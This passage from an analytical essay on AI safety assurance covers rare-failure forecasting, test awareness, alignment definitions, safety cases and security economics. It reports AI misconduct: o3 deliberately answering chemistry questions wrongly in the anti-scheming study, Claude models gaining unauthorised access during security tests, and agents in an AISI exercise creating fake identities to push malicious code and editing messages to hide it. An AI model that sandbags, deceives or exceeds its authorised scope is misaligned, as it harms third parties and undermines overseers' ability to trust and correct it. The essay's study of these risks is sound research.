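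One approach is to extrapolate from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, describe it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary, so each question has some probability of producing a harmful one. Even when that probability is far too small to show up in a few samples, researchers can sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word of a particular harmful answer. They then see how the worst probability grows as they test more questions, and extend the trend. With invented figures, it works like this:

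| Number of questions | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶·⁴ |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 10⁻³·³, or about 1 in 1,900 |

Each time the number of questions rises tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a fifth. Applying this to three more tenfold increases gives the forecast for a million questions. None of the first thousand questions would have looked dangerous in an ordinary test, but the worst of a million could be a real problem, especially if someone asks it repeatedly.

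Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, and forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many questions as they had evaluated. Most forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but too rough to confirm that a product meets an exact limit. The method assumes that the trend continues, so it may miss a failure with a different cause if users ask about something unlike any of the test questions.

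The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, examines a model's inner workings as well as its outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two main approaches to estimating how often a small model would produce a particular word in response to random inputs of a specified kind. They chose words with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and checked the estimates against more than 4 billion samples.

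The first, importance sampling, picks inputs that are likely to cause the failure and then adjusts the measured failure rate to account for that choice. Suppose a model fails only when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase is in one input in a million. A researcher puts it in half of the test inputs, which makes it 500,000 times as common as in ordinary use. If the model fails in 5% of the tests, the ordinary failure rate is 5% divided by 500,000, or one in 10 million. A few hundred tests can then be enough to estimate a rate that would otherwise take many millions of tests to measure.

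The second method, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers a model computes internally on ordinary inputs. The researcher fits a statistical distribution to those numbers and calculates how much of the distribution lies in the region that would produce the failure. This can give an estimate even if nobody has found an input that causes the failure.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than counting failures. But importance sampling needs a way to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible if a model fails only when the input contains something like a secret password. Activation extrapolation might eventually help in such cases, which is the main reason the center is interested in it. So far, the evidence comes from models with at most four layers and failures that consist of one word. Current models are vastly larger,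 and a failure such as giving dangerous medical advice is much harder to define.

### When a measured rate applies to real use

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose AI system, because its range of inputs and outputs is effectively unlimited. This is true of claims about every possible input, but a failure rate doesn't have to cover every input. The rule of three calculates an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of trials alone. If 3,000 conversations are a random sample of what users do, and none goes wrong, the upper limit is 0.1%, however many other things users might have typed.

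The test sample therefore has to come from the use that the claim covers. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one setting to another. A chatbot's record with office workers is weak evidence of how often it will fail with distressed teenagers. Use also changes after release. People who learn that a model is usually right may ask it harder questions and stop checking its answers.

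The trials must be reasonably independent too. Ten thousand questions that a developer makes by changing the names in 50 templates may provide little more evidence than 50 trials. Graders also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half, a test of n questions with no observed failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 6/n instead of 3/n. Graders could easily miss false statements, since the most convincing ones are the hardest to spot.

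The system people use must also be the one that the developer tested, with the same model, instructions, tools and filters. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount, so a long record without failures loses much of its value after a change to safety-critical software. AI developers update their products every few weeks, which leaves little time to build a record. They can test each new version on the old failures, but those tests will not reveal new ones.

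Finally, a failure rate measured in testing applies to deployment only if the test conditions do not affect how often the model fails. The rate does not cover attackers who search for inputs that cause failures, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

Navaie mentions aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate only as an analogy, because researchers working on the most serious AI risks have no comparable accident records, no settled list of ways a system can fail and no stable system to measure. That seems right, and even unlimited testing would not provide a settled list or a stable system.

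Many of these conditions are easier to meet by measuring failure rates after release, as Waymo does, because the sample is then real use. Developers can do this responsibly when each failure does limited harm and they can correct the system before many more occur, but not when even one failure would be intolerable.

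## Misalignment and what would count as solving it

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Testing is a poor guide to this problem if the system behaves better when it suspects a test, or if its first serious failure is irreversible. People who worry about misalignment have therefore proposed other, very different ways to decide when they have done enough.

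### Definitions of success

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, writes about superintelligent AI, which would be vastly better than any human expert at almost every mental task. Carlsmith wants people to get the main benefits of such AI, such as cures for diseases, without a "loss of control", in which AI systems seize power that nobody meant them to have and end up dominating the planet. There are four possible outcomes:

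| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Failed | AI systems take control, and humans cannot correct the problem |
| Avoided | Humans keep control because nobody builds superintelligent agents |
| Handled | People build such agents and keep control, but can safely use them only for limited tasks, such as mathematics |
| Solved | People build such agents, keep control and can safely use their main abilities |

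By this definition, a developer could solve the problem without knowing how to make the next, more powerful system safe or how to keep up with reckless competitors, and somebody else's AI might even be about to take over. Carlsmith admits that it sounds strange to solve a problem and then fail at it later, but thinks safe superintelligent help would be the best way to deal with whatever remained. The target is sensible, but it leaves open what evidence would show that anyone had reached it, because an agent that is safe to use may look just like one that has not misbehaved yet.

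*What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (Jan Leike, 2022) describes a higher standard and a lower one. The higher standard is a "once-and-for-all solution" with four parts: a mathematical theory of alignment, a fair process for finding out what people value, a way to train fully aligned systems, and a formal proof that a particular system is fully aligned. This would require a theorem about the neural network itself, whereas guaranteed safe AI puts a checker around the system. For GPT-3, a 2020 model, the theorem would take up at least 175 gigabytes and cover about 10^10,000 possible inputs.

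Leike's team at OpenAI was working towards the lower standard, a system aligned well enough to do alignment research without causing harm or grabbing power. Such systems might discover the complete solution, or at least keep safety research ahead of each new generation of AI. But somebody has to check their work. Leike relied partly on the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of a proof in Lean, but less clearly true of an argument that a new training method is safe, because the argument might persuade every reader and still be wrong.

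Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, looks for training methods that would work even in the worst case. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes proposing a method, trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces a dangerously misaligned system, and then changing the method to address that story. A story counts against a method even if it is unlikely.

The center's best-known example, from its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the people see nothing wrong, but the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. Its developers want it to tell them so. They can train it on cases where they know the answer, but in those cases an AI that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what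 a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people. The report describes many attempts to ensure that training produces the first kind of AI and not the second, and a way each attempt could fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants AI developers to learn from computer security. His 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* contrasts two ways of protecting a file of passwords. Ordinary paranoia means thinking of ways a thief might reach the file and blocking each one. Someone with a security mindset would store only a hash (a scrambled version) of each password, so a thief who stole the file would gain much less. Yudkowsky would similarly prefer an AI that does not look for ways around its safeguards to one that does and has to be stopped each time.

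Yudkowsky sets a low standard for the outcome. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he would accept a powerful AI that completed a crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He is strict about the reasoning behind a plan because he expects most plans to fail even that standard.

### The worst-case argument

The case for planning around the worst outcome goes roughly as follows:

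1. Training may leave a capable AI system with aims that nobody intended.
2. The system may search for gaps in whatever restrains it.
3. It may behave well in tests, so its developers do not notice.
4. Its first serious failure may be irreversible.
5. Developers therefore need much stronger assurance than a low failure rate in tests.

Unintended aims seem less likely than they did ten years ago. Researchers used to doubt that anyone could teach human values to an AI that learned by trial and error, as game-playing systems did. Language models learn from human writing first. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job because current methods seemed good enough, says models now understand human values "fairly innately" (quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*). Dalrymple, the guaranteed-safety researcher, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from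 40–50%. But a model can understand what people value without acting on it, and the same understanding would help it deceive them.

An AI system may search for gaps in its safeguards, just as the attackers Willison describes look for exceptions. A safeguard that stops 99% of harmful actions offers little protection if the system can work out which ones get through.

One objection is that models have mostly misbehaved by trying too hard to finish a task, without any long-term plan. That seems right so far, but a model trying too hard also searches for gaps. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent from a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

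That example also counts against the idea that models will hide their intentions, because the agent wrote its reasoning where people could read it. Developers can't be sure that later models will do the same, especially if training penalises them for what they write.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a first failure would be irreversible. Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. Leike, who now leads a team at Anthropic, also told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models, but that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, expects many current methods to start breaking down once models reach that point.

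Learning from failures works if today's models fail in similar ways to future ones and developers respond in time. Some harm could also be irreversible even if no AI overpowers humanity. For example, if a model copied itself onto computers around the world, people might be unable to find every copy.

Each premise describes only a possibility, so the combined probability could be small. Suppose someone gives unintended aims a 30% chance. Given those aims, they put the chance of a search for gaps at 50%, the chance that tests then miss the problem at 50%, and the chance that the resulting failure is irreversible at 20%. The combined probability is then 1.5%. Two people who agree on every premise can still disagree about what developers should do, because one may see a 98.5% chance that things turn out fine while the other sees a risk that no regulator would accept from a power station.

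People who accept the argument need not demand a proof, because developers could instead keep the system away from anything it could irreversibly damage, or not build it. Navaie proposes requiring stronger evidence for a safety claim the more severe and harder to reverse the possible failure is. This seems better than holding every system to the same standard, but it still requires judgement, because nobody can deliberately test a system until it causes a catastrophe.

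### Whether alignment is solvable at all

Großmann thinks people should stop treating alignment as a problem with a solution, for three reasons.

First, there is no fixed target. People disagree about values and change their minds, and AI may influence those changes. People who talk to AI systems every day might gradually come to accept more AI independence than they once would have. A system trained to match human values would then be matching values it had helped create. Großmann also warns against calling a system misaligned whenever something goes wrong, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident. Developers need to state the target in advance.

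This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI to embody human values in general. It matters less for avoiding a loss of control, because people with very different values can agree that an AI should not lie to its operators or break into other people's computers.

The second reason is that nobody can guarantee alignment in every situation a system might encounter. Großmann relies partly on Yao's proof and similar results about the difficulty of verifying every possible system, but acknowledges that these results do not rule out success in restricted settings. "Not solvable" therefore means roughly that Leike's once-and-for-all solution is unattainable. Carlsmith's definition does not require such a guarantee. Großmann's better argument is that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and may spread if AI systems copy or influence one another.

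The third reason is that aligned systems may still cause harm together. In one experiment that Großmann describes, groups of AI agents built from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics. No such study has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Still, the general point is convincing, and Carlsmith also says that solving alignment would not be enough in a highly competitive world.

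The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem, so how long the stop lasts depends on what counts as a solution. If a solution has to work for every system in every situation, and Großmann is right that this is impossible, the stop would be permanent, but it might end under Carlsmith's definition.

### The anti-scheming study

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to measure and reduce scheming (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Scheming is a form of misalignment in which an AI system secretly pursues unintended aims while appearing to cooperate. Because aims are hard to observe, the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test.

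In one test, a model finds a document saying that its developer will not release models that score above 50% in chemistry, and then takes a chemistry test. OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

The researchers trained models to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting, including a rule against covert actions and deception. They then used 26 evaluations that differed from the training material:

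| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

For o3, that is about a thirtyfold reduction, but the researchers did not call it a solution. Some covert actions remained after the training, including serious ones. At a rate of 0.4%, a model that faced 173 similar, independent temptations would have a 50% chance of acting covertly at least once.

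A lower count could also mean that the models had become better at hiding their scheming, since training a model not to scheme may instead teach it not to get caught. The two outcomes are difficult to tell apart from the outside. The researchers relied on reading the models' written reasoning, and they expect this method to become less useful as the reasoning departs from ordinary English. They also said they had not addressed the hardest case, a model that already has hidden aims and behaves well during training to protect them.

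Finally, the models often wrote that they thought they were in a test. When the researchers altered the written reasoning to make a model more aware of being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

### How awareness of a test distorts the numbers

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves at rate r when it does not, and recognises a share a of its tests. The measured rate is then

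(1 − a) × r

If r is 1% and the model recognises 29% of tests, testers will measure 0.71%, which is close to r. If it recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would not correct this error, because they would only tighten the limit that the rule of three gives for the rate in tests.

Anthropic has tried to measure such awareness directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of its most capable line of models, privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. This figure does not show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved differently as a result. The other 71% may not give a true picture, because the detection method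 may have missed some of these thoughts. To correct a failure rate, testers would also need to know how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which Schoen and colleagues tried to find out.

Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. A model may attack a real computer because it thinks the computer is part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

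Such incidents are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would understate how often the model does this when it can, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no chance to do the same thing.

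### Safety cases

Since no single number settles the matter, some developers of language models now write safety cases, as Waymo does for its cars. The writer starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a given use, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so a critic can point to the step that fails. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer of advanced AI might use:

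- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- Deference: trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

An inability argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working once models become capable enough. A trustworthiness argument could last longer, but it requires developers to show that good behaviour in tests is sincere.

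Anthropic published an early attempt at something like a safety case in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a longer argument about models that existed by mid-July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It has eight main claims:

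| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm is low from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
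| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low |

Much of the argument depends on models lacking covert capabilities, which are abilities that would let them secretly undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Finding no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none if models can't hide misbehaviour, but weak evidence if they can. The safeguards are also less likely to work if models can hide misbehaviour.

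Invented figures show why this matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned and a 60% chance that safeguards would then prevent a catastrophe. The remaining risk is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. If models had strong covert capabilities, suppose the chance of undetected misalignment would be 10% and safeguards would work only 10% of the time, making the risk 9%. Even a 5% chance that models have such capabilities raises the overall risk from 0.8% to about 1.2%. The same problem affected the independently written programs in the last section, which tended to fail on the same inputs.

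Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations. Two others are that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or behaviour might change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" from the "very low" of its previous report in February, though it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

### METR's verdict

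On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

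METR accepted what Clymer and colleagues call an argument from inability, but found the arguments from control and trustworthiness much less convincing. This is less reassuring than the word "low" suggests, because if Anthropic's next model is much more capable, the main reason for the rating will be weaker even if the company changes nothing else.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

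Other METR work suggests how long the inability argument might last. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but needed more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR saw the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in open-ended research. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

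By November, METR was less sure how large the safety margin was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more access to private information, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic has released more capable models since July, and a verdict based on the July models' limits does not automatically apply to them.

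### The AISI incident

Ten days after the July cutoff for Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5 began to do something that testers had not expected. AISI was comparing seven models on a security exercise in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations:

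| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

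Nine runs in 43 is 21%, much higher than the 0.4% in the anti-scheming study, but the two figures measure different things. AISI's task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages that helped later agents reuse its accounts. The 21% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in its ordinary work.

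The incident is still important evidence against the view that current models are safe because their misbehaviour is mild and easy to see. Agents looked for routes that their operators had not intended, and one of the routes they found was deception, which nobody had asked for. The faulty prompts do not fully explain this, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not say when the agents understood that their actions were real. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its Risk Report, and investigated them later in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

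The incident also partly supports people who expect to learn from failures. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems, stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and is now adding tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block an agent while it works. But the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed, and AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. The malicious code stayed out of the project because a person was suspicious, and a more capable agent might have been more persuasive.

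## Economic standards, from deterring attackers to insuring losses

No court can fine or imprison an AI agent, so punishment could not have deterred the agents in AISI's exercise. Human attackers usually have more to lose, because they spend time and money on attacks that may fail, and they may go to prison. A defender can therefore deter many of them by making attacks unprofitable, even if some attacks would work. The economic standard counts this deterrence as success. It also accepts continued losses if somebody can put a price on them and pay.

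### When an attack does not pay

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit a crime if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time on something else. Let Y be the income from the crime, F the punishment expressed in money, and p the chance of conviction. The criminal's expected utility, or satisfaction, is

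p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into utility. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, and not about the risk, this comes to Y − p × F.

The formula takes the income for granted, but attacks on computer systems often fail, and they take effort. Both are easy to add:

1. If the attack succeeds with probability s and a success is worth G, the average income is s × G.
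2. Subtract C, the cost of the effort, including whatever the attacker could have earned in the same time.
3. Subtract the expected punishment, p × F.
4. The attack does not pay if the result is below zero, which means that

s × G < C + p × F

Suppose a criminal tries to trick a company's AI agent into paying a fake invoice for $100,000. The table uses invented figures, and each row includes the changes from the row above.

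| Situation | Expected gain | Effort | Expected punishment | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent falls for 2% of attempts | $2,000 | $1,500 | 1% × $200,000 = $2,000 | −$1,500 |
| AI tools cut the effort | $2,000 | $50 | $2,000 | −$50 |
| The criminal moves somewhere that will not prosecute | $2,000 | $50 | $0 | $1,950 |
| The company limits the agent's payments to $2,000 | $40 | $50 | $0 | −$10 |

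In the last row, the agent is as easy to fool as before, but fooling it is no longer profitable. The margin is thin, since the attack would become profitable again if the criminal found a way to succeed 4% of the time.

Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted". Beyond some point, extra spending on police, courts and prisons exceeds the cost of the crimes it prevents. A company that reasons this way will deliberately leave some attacks possible, which is sensible for false invoices if the company itself bears the loss. Becker also mentions that judges commonly believe a higher chance of conviction deters people more than a heavier sentence. If this holds for the misuse of AI, tracing more attackers would deter misuse more than threatening longer prison terms.

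### Why attackers leave many weak systems alone

Most internet users have at least one security weakness, such as an old password, yet most come to no apparent harm in a given year, even though a system is often said to be only as secure as its weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this through the attacker's costs and revenue. Someone who attacks people in bulk must pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, so the attack has to be profitable on average.

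Their example is a bank customer whose dog's name is enough to get into the account. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $1 to find out a customer's dog's name, that the name opens one account in 10,000, and that each opened account yields $2,000. An attacker who researches a million people spends $1 million and steals $200,000. Targeting only the hundred vulnerable accounts would be very profitable, but the attacker cannot tell in advance which ones they are.

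In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley separates attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each victim. The second kind reaches far fewer people, so the attacker needs victims who are visibly much more valuable than average. Most people are therefore unlikely to be worth the effort, but a well-known company with a lot of money could be.

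AI weakens the argument by reducing the effort per victim. If a language model can find each dog's name for five cents, the same attack costs $50,000 and earns a profit of $150,000. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, describes a model by Carlini and colleagues in which an exploit's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. A flaw in a niche program with 500 users, each worth $20 to a criminal, is worth $10,000 before those costs. No criminal would spend $50,000 to find it, but one might spend $1,000. A small company that has never been attacked may therefore have been protected mainly by the cost of an attacker's time.

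The reasoning also fails for attackers who do not want money. Someone who wants to kill strangers with a biological weapon may not fear prison either. The defender has to make the attack harder than that person can manage, which is why developers of jailbreak safeguards count the hours of expert work needed to break them. Governments pose a different problem, since they may gain a great deal from an attack and have little reason to fear a foreign court.

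### The dispute over distillation

In 2026 American AI companies faced attackers they could not easily punish. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory making similar accusations against those companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

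*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, with some grounds. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained models on their work illegally.

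Whoever is right about that, the companies have a clear incentive, which Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". At a hypothetical price of $1 per exchange, which is probably too high, the 16 million exchanges would have cost the three companies $16 million in total, while leading American developers spend billions on computing power for training. The answers can also be reused. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes researchers in Shanghai who turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages.

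The size of the benefit is less certain. AsiaOne quotes a US official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and listed distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Under the deterrence condition, the American side has three options. One is to raise C, the cost of getting the answers. Anthropic bans accounts, but the services that resell access to Claude quickly replace them. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

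Companies can also reduce what attackers gain. The security agencies advise them to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training data. This works wherever the attacker lives. But detection is sometimes wrong, and an honest customer could then receive worse answers without knowing it. A visible refusal would at least let that customer complain.

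The last option is to raise the expected punishment. Just Security's article considers criminal charges impractical, because the United States would struggle to enforce them against people in China. It proposes sanctions in phases:

1. Put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.
2. Sanction the executives, engineers and resellers involved, and stop American cloud companies from renting the developers computing power for training.
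3. If the conduct continues, block the companies' dealings with Americans altogether.

The case of Zhipu AI, one of the accused companies, is a reason to doubt the first step. The US government put Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025, but according to the security agencies, the company had still distilled billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. It was listed for helping China's military, so the listing did not test a threat aimed specifically at distillation. The listing may even have made distillation more attractive, because a company that cannot buy enough chips has more use for answers computed on someone else's. Sanctions can also hurt the country that imposes them, and Just Security's article warns that China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals.

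Raising the cost of distillation may be working better. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation have become more effective. The report relies on one anonymous source for this, and Z.AI released a smaller model in the meantime that it says matches much larger ones. If the report is correct, the safeguards are a useful mitigation that helped delay a competitor without stopping it. Whether they were worth the money depends on how much the delay is worth to the American companies.

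### How much to spend on protection

Defenders have to balance costs too. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. If v is the chance of a breach without further spending, L is the loss from a breach, and S(z) is the chance of a breach after spending z, the company should choose the z that makes

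S(z) × L + z

as small as possible. Suppose a breach would cost $4 million and has a 10% chance of happening this year, so the expected loss is $400,000. Spending $100,000 halves the chance, spending $200,000 cuts it to a third, and so on.

| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
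| $200,000 | 3.3% | $133,000 | $333,000 |
| $300,000 | 2.5% | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The best amount to spend on security is $100,000, which is 25% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the original expected loss for two broad families of functions relating security spending to the probability of a breach. People often quote this as a general rule for security budgets.

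The rule assumes that the company cares only about averages, makes a single decision, and knows the size of the loss. It also assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that attackers do not look for ways around the defences. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other functions satisfying Gordon and Loeb's general conditions can raise the best amount to spend to as much as 50% of the expected loss, and that relaxing the conditions slightly can raise it to nearly 100%.

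The assumption of diminishing returns also excludes fixes, which remove all of the risk at once. If the company in the example could buy a fix for $250,000, it would be cheaper overall than any option in the table, even though the price is 62.5% of the expected loss. The 37% rule is therefore a poor reason to reject a fix as too expensive.

*The Iterated Weakest Link* describes a defender who can pay to block each of several possible threats but is unsure which ones attackers will use. The defender can rationally let some attacks succeed rather than pay for defences that turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic's practice of blocking jailbreaks as it discovers them is somewhat similar. Waiting for an attack to reveal a weak safeguard is acceptable for narrow jailbreaks that do limited harm, but not for biological weapons.

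Perhaps the most important assumption for AI is whose losses count. Suppose the breach would also cost strangers $36 million, which the company would not have to pay. The total expected loss is now $4 million and the best amount to spend rises to about $532,000, but the company still has no financial reason to spend more than $100,000.

### What makes a risk insurable

The company still expects to lose $200,000 a year after spending the best amount. It could set money aside, but a breach would cost $4 million all at once, so it may prefer to pay an insurer to take the risk, the response that NIST calls transfer. Insurers are happiest with a risk when:

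- they can sell cover to many customers with similar risks
- the losses are not correlated, so one customer's loss does not make another's more likely
- they can measure how often losses happen
- there is a limit to how large a loss can be.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. It should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million in total. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will be between about 80 and 120 in 95% of years. If the insurer charges each company $1,300 a year, it collects $13 million, enough to pay 130 claims before its own expenses.

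Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and that one fault in the model would hit them all at once. In 99 years out of 100 there are no claims. In the other year there are 10,000, costing $1 billion. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer could go bankrupt.

Insurers have several ways to control what they take on:

- The premium, the price of the policy, can be higher for riskier customers, which rewards those who become safer.
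- A deductible makes the customer pay the first part of each loss, so that being insured does not make the customer careless.
- An audit checks the customer's precautions before or during the policy.
- An exclusion removes losses that the insurer cannot price or could not afford.

AI easily meets the condition about numbers because so many companies now use it. Waymo has built up good data on losses from its driverless taxis, but most uses of AI have no such data. Correlated losses are the bigger problem, because thousands of businesses depend on the same few models.

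### How insurers treat AI now

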